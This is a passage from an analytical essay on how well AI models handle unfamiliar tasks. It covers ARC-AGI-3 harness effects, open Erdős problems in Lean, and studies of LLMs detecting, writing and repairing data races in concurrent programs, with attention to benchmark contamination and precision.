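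François Chollet, who created ARC, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but not a harness built for the benchmark. The Foundation had seen one such harness, designed at Duke University around a few public games, raise Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but leave it at 0% on another. Its developers had supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

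The 99.9% score is better evidence than the 62.7% of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the 62.7% also depends on how well Astra takes notes. Both harnesses use the same network to work out the rules, and the Provider Adapter, which worked on nearly all of the hidden games, supplies no strategy. A person who forgot every thought after each move and kept only brief notes would also play worse, but that would not show that they couldn't learn new rules. The 99.9% is still a score for the whole system, since the network could not match it without its earlier reasoning.

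Memory alone does not explain Astra's result, because without the two settings Astra did better on the hidden games than Sol had done with them on the easier public games. The fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, both from official harnesses without these settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

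At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of the levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by trying everything. It kept track of each game in its own shorthand. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. However, the maximum-effort run cost about $315 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

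### Whether the games are still new

The private games are secret, but developers have had time to study their format. The Foundation published three games in July 2025 and 25 at the launch in March 2026, so a developer could have trained its models on thousands of imitations of them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra was trained this way.

The same doubt arose over Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, almost four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. It also describes the model's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 only tied with two other models on Witness, and improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3.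 It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built on common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used, and one game is weak evidence. Even if developers did train on similar games, the models would still have to combine familiar mechanics in arrangements they had not seen, which Astra did almost perfectly. The human testers had probably played video games before too. But such training would make the scores weaker evidence of how a model handles a kind of task nobody has prepared it for.

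The scores from March 2026 are closer to that situation, because the developers had seen little of the format. But they are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's models, at least, played without access to their earlier reasoning. Restoring it later nearly tripled Sol's score. The March models may therefore have been better at learning new games than a score of 0.50% suggests, although even triple that score would be very low.

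ARC-AGI-3 also covers only one kind of novelty. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra's result amounts to general intelligence.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Research mathematics offers problems whose answers cannot be in the training data, because nobody knows them. Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test for which Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems that were still open. He picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and included only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. All 68 were open in August 2026.

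A model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so that software can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had a collection of mathematics papers and tools such as computer algebra, but no internet access.

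| Model | Problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 |

Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proved another for $247. Each took about 15 hours. Epoch AI then ran Astra many more times with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. It solved the first conjecture in all six attempts and the second in all four, but solved the other three problems in only some attempts. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

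The failures are weak evidence about generalisation. No person had solved these problems either, and the list excludes any that AI systems had already solved. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August 2026. The requirement to use Lean is another obstacle. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another of Erdős's conjectures in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. A model could find the right argument for one of the 68 problems and still run out of money before completing a proof that Lean accepts.

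The successes are stronger evidence, because Astra could not have recalled a solution that did not exist. They do not show that it needed a new method, since combining published techniques in a way nobody had tried can also produce a proof. Mathematicians had not yet assessed the five solutions when Epoch AI published them. Later models may have the answers in their training data, so Epoch AI plans to compare them only on problems that were still unsolved at their training cutoffs.

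## Finding data races in test programs

There is usually a definite answer to whether a short program contains a data race, whereas it is a matter of judgement whether the solution to an open mathematics problem needed a new idea. Researchers have published thousands of test programs with the answers attached. Conventional race detectors are a useful comparison because they apply the same rule to every program, familiar or not.

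### How conventional detectors decide

In the following program, two threads share the variables y and v and a lock m.

| Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|
| add 1 to y | take lock m |
| take lock m | add 1 to v |
| add 1 to v | release lock m |
| release lock m | add 1 to y |

Both threads hold m when they change v, but neither holds a lock when it changes y, so there is a data race on y.

*Eraser* (Savage, Burrows and colleagues, 1997) used a similar example to present a detector based on locksets. For each variable, Eraser keeps the set of locks that threads have held at every access so far. The set starts with all the locks in the program. At each access, Eraser removes any lock that the current thread is not holding, and reports a race if the set becomes empty. Here the set for v stays at {m}. The set for y ends up empty whichever thread runs first, so Eraser always reports the race.

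Some safe programs break this rule. A thread often sets up a variable before any other thread can reach it, and any number of threads can safely read a variable that no longer changes. Eraser therefore starts to shrink the set only when a second thread accesses the variable, and it reports nothing while the threads only read it. Savage and colleagues concede that this can hide a race. If a thread shares a variable before it finishes setting it up, Eraser detects the mistake only if the second thread happens to access the variable before the set-up ends.

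Eraser reports some races that do not exist. Suppose thread A sets y to zero and then starts thread B, which adds one to y without a lock. The two accesses can never overlap, but no lock protects y, so Eraser reports a race.

Most detectors in use today, including ThreadSanitizer, which comes with common compilers, work out which steps must come before which others. *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples* (Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines this happens-before order by three rules. Each step of a thread comes before that thread's later steps. The release of a lock comes before any later taking of the same lock. If one step comes before a second, and the second before a third, the first comes before the third. The detector reports a race when two threads access the same variable, at least one of them writes, and neither access comes before the other.

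Suppose thread A runs first. A changes y and releases the lock m, then B takes m and changes y. The lock orders the two changes, so the detector reports nothing, although the program has a race. If B takes the lock first, the lock does not order the changes to y, and the detector reports the race.

Detectors track the order with vector clocks. In a program with two threads, each thread keeps two counts, one of its own steps and one of the other thread's latest step known to come before its own. A thread that releases a lock stores a copy of its counts with the lock, and the next thread to take the lock raises any of its own counts that are lower than the copy's. Adding 1 to a variable takes two steps, a read and a write. If A runs first, it writes y at (2, 0) and releases m at (6, 0). B then takes the lock and reads y at (6, 5). Neither number in (2, 0) is higher than its counterpart in (6,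 5), so A's write comes before B's read in this order. If B runs first, it writes y at (0, 6). A then reads y at (1, 0), because it has not yet taken the lock that B released. Since 6 is higher than 0, B's write does not come before A's read in this order, and the detector reports a race.

A happens-before report is proof of a race, and these detectors do not wrongly report the program in which A starts B, because starting a thread also puts steps in order. However, they miss races that don't show up in the observed run. They also do extra work at every step, which slows the program so much that developers mostly use them for testing before release. Al Thokair and colleagues propose checking a fixed number of steps, however long the run. O'Callahan and Choi, in *Hybrid Dynamic Data Race Detection*, combine happens-before with locksets and get fewer false positives than with locksets alone.

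An LLM that only reads the code does not depend on which thread ran first, so it could find the race on y in every case, as a static tool could. But it is not guaranteed to apply either rule, and may instead use a shortcut, such as checking whether the code has threads and shared variables.

### The first tests on DataRaceBench

DataRaceBench is a public collection of short programs, first released in 2017 to compare race detectors. Its programs use OpenMP, a system in which the programmer marks a loop and the compiler divides its repetitions among several threads. In one program, repetition i sets a[i] to a[i+1] + 1. This program has a race because one thread may read a[i+1] while another, working on the next repetition, is changing it.

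Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested four models on 198 of these programs, about half of which contain a race. They removed the comments and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether each program had a race. They measured precision (the share of reported races that are real), recall (the share of races found) and F1, which is high only when both are high.

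The table gives the models' results with the prompt that worked best, which asked them to first analyse which steps depend on which data. Intel Inspector is a conventional dynamic tool. The last row gives the score a program would get by always answering "yes".

| Detector | Races found | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Inspector | 88 | 44 | 66.7% | 88.9% | 0.762 |
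| GPT-4 | 78 | 28 | 73.6% | 78.0% | 0.757 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 54 | 56.1% | 69.0% | 0.619 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 66 | 55 | 54.5% | 66.0% | 0.597 |
| StarChat-beta | 63 | 61 | 50.8% | 63.0% | 0.563 |
| Always "yes" | 100 | 98 | 50.5% | 100% | 0.671 |

GPT-4 came close to the conventional tool. The other three models had a lower F1 than the 0.671 for always answering "yes", so their scores are no evidence that they could recognise races. Fine-tuning the two open models on examples from the same collection raised StarChat-beta's F1 from 0.546 to 0.598 and left Llama 2's almost unchanged, with both still below 0.671.

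GPT-4's score fell sharply when it also had to give details of the race, such as the variables, their locations in the code and whether each access was a read or a write. It got these right for only 14 of the 100 racy programs, for an F1 of 0.193. A model that can detect a race but cannot locate it may be relying on the program's general appearance. But language models of that time were also poor at counting lines, so some of the wrong answers may have come from a correct analysis with a wrong location. These results are three years old and are mainly useful as a starting point.

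### Sequential consistency and relaxed memory models

The interleavings described so far assume sequential consistency, which means that all the threads' steps happen in a single order, and each thread's own steps stay in the order the programmer wrote them. Real processors reorder some steps to save time. A memory model defines which reorderings they may make.

Under total store order (TSO), a thread's write may wait in a buffer while the thread reads another variable. If one thread sets x to 1 and then reads y, while another sets y to 1 and then reads x, both can read the old value 0. Under sequential consistency, at least one would read 1. Partial store order (PSO) also lets one thread's writes to different variables take effect out of order.

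Researchers test such rules with litmus tests, tiny programs in which some outcome is possible under one memory model but not another. In the following test, x and y can end as 2 and 3 only under PSO.

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|
| set x to 2 | set y to 3 |
| set y to 1 | set x to 4 |

For x to end as 2, thread 1 must write x after thread 2 does. For y to end as 3, thread 2 must write y after thread 1 does. These can't both happen if the threads keep their order, because thread 1 writes x before y and thread 2 writes y before x, so each write would have to come before itself. PSO allows thread 1's write to y to take effect before its write to x, so the order can be y = 1, y = 3, x = 4, x = 2.

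In *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs across Memory Models*, Jain and Purandare (2025) tested five language models on 25 litmus tests and on 34 programs from SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verification tools. They report that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 had a robust understanding of concurrency problems under sequential consistency, but that all five language models struggled under relaxed memory models.

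Their own figures give little support to the first half of this claim. Eight of the SV-COMP programs had a data race. GPT-4o found all eight, but it also reported a race in each of the 26 race-free programs. Mistral Large 2 found all eight and wrongly reported 13. GPT-4 did best, with seven races found and seven false positives, but its 76% accuracy was no higher than it would have been if it had answered "no" every time.

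None of the litmus tests had a data race, because every access to shared variables was atomic, meaning that no other thread could interfere halfway through it. GPT-4o correctly reported no data race in 22 of the 25 cases, GPT-4 in 14 and GPT-3.5 in none. In one case, GPT-3.5 recommended adding locks or atomic operations, although the program already used atomic operations throughout. Its answer was apparently based on the fact that two threads shared a variable, not on how they accessed it.

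The wording of the question may have contributed, because the models had to say whether they could "identify a potential data race", which encourages them to answer yes. Some of these programs also have a race condition in the broader sense, because their result depends on timing, and people also confuse race conditions with data races.

Under relaxed memory models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had to judge whether an assertion, a condition that the program checks at the end, could fail. GPT-4 was correct for 18 of the 25 tests (72%) and identified every assertion that could fail. But it answered "could fail" for 21 of the tests, and giving that answer every time would have scored about 56%, the same as GPT-4o's score.

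The models' explanations are more informative than their verdicts. Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o correctly described what TSO and PSO permit, then wrongly concluded that x and y could not end as 2 and 3 in the test above. GPT-4 correctly answered that they could, but gave no order of steps that produces this result. None of the models produced an execution that used the reorderings the rules allow within a thread. They had learned the textbook description but could not apply it to a four-line program, as one would expect if their training data contained many explanations of memory models and few worked examples. The models' training data is unknown, though, and the task is hard for programmers too. All five models predate the current reasoning models, so these results are weak evidence about models in 2026.

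### A larger comparison with conventional tools

At the Internetware conference in July 2026, researchers presented a much larger comparison, covering more than 3,950 files and 1.4 million lines of code from standard benchmarks, verification tasks based on the Linux kernel, and real projects. The models had between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. The researchers asked them directly, asked them to reason step by step, and used them in an agent workflow that divides the search for races into several stages. They then compared the best combination with conventional tools, including ThreadSanitizer and the static analysers OpenRace and SVF.

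The agent had the highest F1, with recall similar to the conventional tools' and significantly higher precision. The precision advantage was presumably mainly over static tools, since a correctly working happens-before detector reports only real races. The agent also did not need to compile or run the programs. These results are a large change from 2023, when GPT-4 roughly matched one tool on tiny programs.

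Real projects don't come with a complete list of their races, so the results on that part of the data depend on how the researchers decided which reports were right. The comparison also favours methods that need no set-up. ThreadSanitizer can find a race only if someone compiles the program and runs it with inputs that reach the faulty code, which is hard to do for thousands of files from different projects.

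The agent and the conventional tools made false reports in different kinds of code, so checking one method's reports with the other could remove many of the false ones. The difference also suggests that the models were not simply imitating the tools' reasoning.

### When the property holds and when it does not

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, separated two abilities that a single score combines: confirming that a sound program is sound, and finding the fault in a faulty one. They chose 500 tasks from SV-COMP 2025, 100 for each of five properties:

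- memory safety (the program never uses memory that it shouldn't)
- absence of overflow (no calculation exceeds the range of its number type)
- termination (the program always ends)
- reachability (a marked error function never runs)
- absence of data races

For each property, half of the programs satisfy it and half violate it. In the original collection, about 80% satisfy it, so a model could score about 80% by always answering that the property holds.

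Most of the 14 models tested scored over 90% when the property held. On programs that violated it, scores ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 38.7% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, and they fell further for long programs. The table shows the percentage scores for data races.

| Model | Race-free, all lengths | Racy, all lengths | Race-free, 101–400 lines | Racy, 101–400 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 100 | 93.8 |
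| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100 | 96.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.0 | 89.5 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96.5 | 54.5 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 49.5 | 97.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.0 | 37.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |

Mistral Large 3 was right about every long race-free program but wrong about seven in eight of the long racy ones, probably because it answered "okay" unless it noticed a fault. Proving a program race-free requires considering every interleaving, but a model is marked correct for answering "okay" even if it hasn't proved anything. To find a race, it has to notice one particular pair of accesses, and a longer program has more places to look. In one run of all the models over all five properties, the models missed 1,069 violations and falsely reported only 148.

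The figures for long racy programs are rough because they evidently come from only eight programs with four attempts each. But the weaker models also scored lower on long programs for the other properties. Mistral Large 3 found 50.2% of all violations but only 12.5% of those in long programs. Opus 4.7 fell from 92.0% to 82.8%, though its score for data races alone barely fell.

Size explains little of the difference between models. GPT-OSS-20B found 84.1% of violations, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, found about half. Bayer and colleagues conclude that training data and objectives matter more than size. They ran the models without an extended chain of thought. When they turned it on for Qwen3-32B, its average score across sound and faulty programs rose from 76.2% to 86.5%, which implies that it found about 78% of violations instead of 57%. The drop in the table is therefore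 partly a result of running the models without extended reasoning. However, a comparison of two DeepSeek models, one of them built for reasoning, showed no such gain.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the errors by cause. Of the 205 missed data races, it attributed 106 to a failure to consider the interleaving or input that triggers the race. In another 72, the model being tested had noticed the problem but dismissed it, often because it would do little harm in practice. Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral, made the same kind of error in a memory-safety task where the program wrote 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure. It worked out both numbers but called the extra byte acceptable because it would not cause a crash, which was a failure to apply the stated rule rather than to understand the code. The proportions are approximate because the researchers checked only some of Opus 4.7's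 classifications by hand, and Opus 4.7 was itself one of the models tested.

### Whether training on traces carries over

Bayer and colleagues then tried to teach Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to find more violations. They used symbolic execution, a form of program analysis that treats the inputs as unknowns. It follows each path through the code and records the conditions under which the program takes that path. For example, when the code tests whether x is greater than 5, the analysis follows one path for x > 5 and another for x ≤ 5. If a path leads to a fault, its conditions describe the inputs that cause the fault.

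A tool called Soteria produced such traces for C programs from GitHub. It checks for memory errors, buffer overflows and undefined behaviour, but not for data races, termination or reachability. The researchers trained the model on 3,208 traces in which Soteria proved that a fault occurs for all feasible inputs. They used only files without include lines, which C programs normally use to access a thread library, so few of the programs can have had threads.

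The results combine two changes, training on the traces and turning on the chain of thought. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Qwen3-8B | All properties: holds | All properties: violated | Data races: holds | Data races: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no reasoning | 90.7 | 49.4 | 83.0 | 57.5 |
| No training, reasoning | 85.4 | 48.0 | 76.5 | 45.0 |
| Training, no reasoning | 80.0 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 65.5 |
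| Training, reasoning | 78.0 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 69.0 |

Without reasoning, the training mostly made the model more likely to report faults. It found more races but also called many more race-free programs racy, and its average score across the two groups fell from 70% to 62%. When both models reasoned, training raised the share of races found from 45% to 69%, with almost no change on race-free programs. Results on termination and reachability also improved in this comparison, by 12 and 16.5 points, although Soteria had checked for neither.

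The case for transfer to data races is weaker when the trained model is compared with the untrained model without reasoning, which did better on races than the untrained model with reasoning. Against that baseline, the gain was 11.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and accuracy on race-free programs fell by 7 points. Much of the overall fall in accuracy on sound programs came from answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Among complete answers, the trained model correctly judged 90.8% of sound programs and 77.1% of faulty ones, compared with 91.2% and 50.8% for the original model.

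Practice in tracing memory errors probably helped with other properties, including some that were absent from the traces. The model had presumably read about data races in its earlier training, and it gained a habit of following the program's state step by step. This habit was easy to disrupt. Training on the same C files without the traces lowered the share of violations found to 40.2%, and so did training on all 34,495 traces, most of which showed no clear fault. When the researchers converted the traces from web-page format to plain text, the model with reasoning found only 33.2% of violations, and 45% of its answers contained no usable verdict. The experiment used only one small model, so it's uncertain whether a frontier model would gain anything.

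### Predicting whether a program ends

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ends, and the same is true of many other properties, including reachability and memory safety. Verification tools handle many programs and give no answer for the rest. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with such tools on all 2,328 termination tasks of SV-COMP 2025.

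The competition awards two points for a correct "terminates" and none for "unknown", but deducts 32 for a wrong "terminates". The researchers therefore drew ten answers per program and counted the verdict only if all ten agreed. With this method, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind the tool PROTON. However, the models did not compete under the official conditions, and ten answers from a large model probably cost more than the tools' 15 minutes of processor time.

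A competitor earns a point for a program that can run forever only if it also supplies a witness, which is a description of an endless path through the program that another tool can check. GPT-5 correctly identified nearly all such programs, but only 41.4% of its correct verdicts came with a valid witness. The researchers used only one checking tool, which may have rejected some acceptable witnesses. Still, GPT-4 showed a similar gap on DataRaceBench, where its verdicts were often right but the details were usually wrong.

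The format caused part of the problem. For 40 short programs, the researchers asked instead for a logical condition, such as "x is negative and y is zero", that describes exactly the inputs for which the program never ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% of these right at the first attempt, and 76.7% on 40 harder programs involving products and squares. Such a condition is hard to guess, so a right answer is good evidence that the model had worked out what the program does.

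GPT-5's remaining errors were mostly in programs with several threads, and it made almost none on loops, arrays and recursion. This fits the view that interleavings are particularly hard for models, but Sultan and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Multi-threaded programs are also harder for conventional tools, so the model's difficulty may have causes unrelated to the training data.

### Whether the test programs are in the training data

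All of these test suites are public, and some include the answers. The DataRaceBench program with the loop is in a file whose name ends in "yes", and a comment at the top lists the racing variables with their line and column numbers. *DataRaceBench V1.4.1 and DataRaceBench-ML V0.1* (2023) publishes the collection in a form meant for both training and testing language models. Chen and colleagues stripped the comments from their prompts, but a model may still have learned them during training.

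Chen and colleagues found no sign of DataRaceBench in the published sources of Llama 2's and StarChat-beta's training data, but they had no comparable sources to check for GPT-4. GPT-4's failure to name the variables is mild evidence that it had not memorised the benchmark's comments, though it could still have learned which programs contain data races.

Bayer and colleagues did not test for contamination from SV-COMP, but they consider it unlikely that the training data contain the verdicts next to the programs. That is open to doubt, because the collection has been public for years and includes the expected answers in separate files, which Jain and Purandare used to check their own answers. Many of the programs are also variants of one another. Jain and Purandare's 34 include "queue", "queue-longer" and "queue-longest", so a model trained on one of these has in effect been trained on the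 others.

Sultan and colleagues give four reasons memorisation is unlikely to explain their results. The models did well in the new answer format, which did not exist online. Their scores fell as programs got longer. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, did much worse. Renaming functions and variables made no difference.

The first reason is the most convincing, although it covers only short programs. The second and third are weak because long programs are also harder to memorise and newer models may have seen the tests more often. Renaming rules out recall that depends on the exact text, but a model could still recognise a program's structure. A model that remembered the answer but not the reason would also give right verdicts with invalid witnesses. The researchers leave more thorough changes to the programs for future work.

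The weaker models' results are evidence against memorisation. Mistral Large 3 would not have missed seven out of eight long racy programs if it had learned the verdicts. Contamination remains possible for the strongest models, so a good score on DataRaceBench or SV-COMP is not by itself evidence that they can succeed on unfamiliar code. A better test would be to remove a lock from a known race-free program, or add one to a racy program, and check whether the model changes its answer.

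### Precision when races are rare

A score can be misleading even when it doesn't depend on memorisation, because about half of the programs in most of these tests are faulty. The tool in the earlier example of label shift flags 90% of faulty code and 10% of sound code, so its precision on such a test is 90%. In a real project of 10,000 files where only 1% contain a race, it would flag 90 of the 100 files with races, but also 990 files without one. Its precision would then be 90 / 1,080, or about 8%, so a developer would have to check an average of 12 reports to find one race.

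The next table applies this calculation to three of the results above, assuming that the detectors would make errors at the same rates on real code. This assumption is optimistic for code that is longer and less tidy than the test programs.

| Detector and test | Recall | Race-free programs wrongly reported | Precision if 1% are racy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Inspector, DataRaceBench | 88.9% | 45% | 1.9% |
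| GPT-4, DataRaceBench | 78.0% | 29% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SV-COMP | 96.5% | 0.5% | 66% |

GPT-4 and Opus 4.7 differ far more here than their recall suggests, because almost all files are race-free and the result therefore depends mainly on false positives. For the same reason, the 66% precision is very uncertain. It is based on one false positive in 200 tests, four on each of 50 race-free programs. If the true false positive rate were 3%, which such a small sample cannot exclude, the precision would be about 25%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a detector would have to check about 300 separate race-free programs without a false positive.

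## Writing and repairing concurrent code, with and without checking tools

A model that finds races in other people's programs may still write them into its own. Judging a program requires only a verdict, but writing or repairing one requires choosing locks that work in every interleaving. In practice, models also work alongside compilers, tests and analysis tools that catch some of their mistakes. Good results are then partly due to the tools, and further experiments are needed to measure how much the tools contribute.

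### A queue that hands out the same job twice

Ordinary tests often miss concurrency bugs, as a work-stealing queue illustrates. Programs use these queues to share work among threads. Each thread takes the newest job from its own queue, and a thread with nothing to do steals the oldest job from another thread's queue. "Head" is the position of the oldest job, and "tail" is the first free position after the newest. To take a job, the owner lowers tail by one, checks that head is not above the new tail, and takes the job there. A thief checks that head is below tail, takes the job at head, and raises head by one.

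Suppose one job is left, at position 0.

| Step | Owner | Thief | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | checks that 0 is below 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | lowers tail | | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | checks that head is not above 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | takes the job | | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | | takes the same job | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | | raises head | 1 | 0 |

Both threads now run the same job. If the job is to charge a customer, the customer pays twice.

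With three steps per thread there are 20 interleavings, and in seven of them the job is handed out twice. But these steps take billionths of a second, so one thread nearly always finishes before the other starts. If a harmful interleaving occurs once in a million runs, a thousand test runs have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it, so the test would almost certainly pass whether or not the bug had been fixed. A model checker tries all 20 interleavings, including the seven harmful ones.

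To fix this bug, the thief and the owner must both claim the last job by raising head in a single uninterruptible step that works only if head is still 0. The obvious repair, changing only the thief, stops two thieves from stealing the same job but leaves this bug in place, because the owner still never changes head. A race detector may not reveal the bug, because if every access to head and tail is atomic, the program has no data race on them, even though the interleaving in the table can still happen.

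### Concurrent programs written by models

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, asked 23 models to write concurrent Java programs and checked them with Java Pathfinder, a model checker. Of the 115 problems, 43 came from a standard concurrency textbook. The other 72 are variations that Google's Gemini wrote and the researchers kept after checking them by hand. The variations are based on only 24 of the textbook problems, so those 24 and their variations make up 83% of the test.

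Each prompt limited the number of threads and repetitions to keep the number of interleavings manageable. The checker looked for data races, deadlocks, threads that never get to run, and unhandled exceptions (errors that stop a thread). It also rejected programs that used only one thread. The table gives the results for five models, with error counts for the first attempt.

| Model | First attempt correct | At least one of three correct | Did not compile | Races | Deadlocks | Unhandled exceptions | Checker failed |
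|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% | 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% | 0 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% | 11 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

The weaker models mostly failed to write valid Java. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini almost always succeeded, and most of their remaining errors appeared only when the program ran. Not all of these were concurrency errors, since unhandled exceptions include ordinary mistakes such as using an empty variable.

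The error counts are rough. For example, the paper lists only 28 errors for Gemini's 39 failed programs. The last column covers programs on which the checker itself crashed or ran out of resources. Huang and colleagues counted these as wrong, although they may have been correct. If they were all correct, Claude and GPT-5 would tie at 93 out of 115.

The checker also accepts some wrong programs, because it looks for certain kinds of fault and has no description of what the program should do. Huang and colleagues read 115 of the 829 programs that passed and judged 106 (92%) correct. In one of the other nine, two threads were supposed to share a server's status, but each created its own copy. Threads that share nothing cannot have a race, so the checker found no fault.

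Of the 23 programs that failed by using a single thread, 19 were designed for several threads but never started any. In one of these, the model wrote a vehicle tracker around a table that many threads can safely use, but the main program only created the tracker and then stopped. The models may have known the standard components of concurrent programs without working through how those programs run. They may also have misread the task as a request for a safe component rather than a complete program.

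These problems are poor evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because the textbook is widely used and the variations keep the concurrency pattern of the originals. The book mostly prints fragments, so memorised code would be of limited help, but the ideas are certainly familiar. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. In late 2025, even the best models sometimes wrote races and deadlocks into short programs of a well-known kind. These results don't establish how often the models of October 2026 do so.

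The results for three attempts suggest how much a checker adds. A developer with Java Pathfinder could ask GPT-5 for three programs and keep one that passes, which would raise the success rate from 77% to 91% without changing the model. If GPT-5 had been equally likely to solve every problem, three attempts would have solved almost 99% of them. But it failed ten problems all three times, so its errors were concentrated in certain problems, where another attempt helps less.

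Comparing code with a reference solution can't replace checking it, because a program with a missing lock can look almost identical to a correct one. Mistral 7B scored higher than WizardCoder 33B on CodeBLEU, a popular measure of similarity (0.50 against 0.46), but it solved 3% of the problems at the first attempt, while WizardCoder solved 42%.

### Repairing races in a company's code

A repair has to remove the bug in every interleaving without introducing a new one. Adding locks can cause a deadlock. If one thread takes lock m and then n, while another takes n and then m, each can wait forever for the other. Locking two steps separately when they must run as a unit can remove a data race but leave the underlying bug, as in the earlier MySQL example.

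*DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines LLMs with program analysis to repair data races in Go, a language common in web services. Developers at Uber had used it in their work for 18 months when the paper was written. New data races of many kinds keep appearing in the company's large codebase, so the tool has to handle more than one standard mistake.

Long use inside a company is good evidence that the tool is practical, though four of the five authors work at Uber. It is weaker evidence about the model, because the program analysis may account for much of the tool's success. It also provides little evidence about unfamiliar tasks, since ordinary business software in a popular language is probably well represented in the training data.

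### Tests written by a model, races found by a tool

In most such systems, the model and the tools do different jobs, and an experiment can remove one of them to see the effect. Cao, He and colleagues did this in *Themis* for a system that finds concurrency bugs in distributed software, which runs on many machines. In these bugs, at least one of the conflicting operations comes from another machine's request.

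One of the bugs is in MapReduce, a program for processing large amounts of data. A function checks that a table contains an entry for a task, removes the entry and uses it. If another request kills the task between the check and the removal, the entry is already gone and the function crashes. Each operation on the table is safe when threads share it, so the fault is that another thread can act between the two steps, as in the MySQL bug.

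Themis found it in three stages, starting with static analysis, which identified the conflicting lines. Claude 4 then wrote a test that submitted a job, waited for it to start, found the running task and sent both requests at once. But the test gave the wrong state for the task, so the request to kill it never reached the table. A fuzzer, which runs a program repeatedly with altered inputs, found the right state within 2.4 minutes because Themis had supplied it with constants from the code. Themis then forced the threads into the harmful order, and the function crashed.

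Across eight systems, the static analysis produced 239 suspected faults. Claude wrote tests that ran without errors for 228 of them, and Cao and colleagues count 204 as real. Many shared a cause, so the 204 faults came from 58 bugs, 52 of them new. Developers had confirmed six of the new bugs when the paper appeared. For the other 46, the researchers' evidence was the failures they had produced and the documentation, which did not tell users to avoid such requests.

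The model did a substantial share of the work. Cao and colleagues write that its tests rarely reached the conflicting lines without further adjustment, but their figures imply that 148 of the 228 did. The tests require long sequences of steps that differ from system to system, which earlier template-based methods could not easily produce.

Claude did much worse at the other stages. When the researchers asked it to find ten bugs in the code of one system without static analysis, none of the ten it reported was real. The result was the same when they first showed it six known bugs. In another experiment, Claude adjusted the inputs in place of the fuzzer and succeeded in only 6 of 30 cases.

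The first of these experiments was an uneven comparison. It covered one system and used just under two million tokens per prompt, while the full version of Themis used an average of about 14 million tokens per system. The model was also prompted only to scan the code, not to test whether its findings were correct. The experiment is good evidence that a single request to Claude 4 was no replacement for Themis, but we can infer little from it about an agent that can spend days running experiments.

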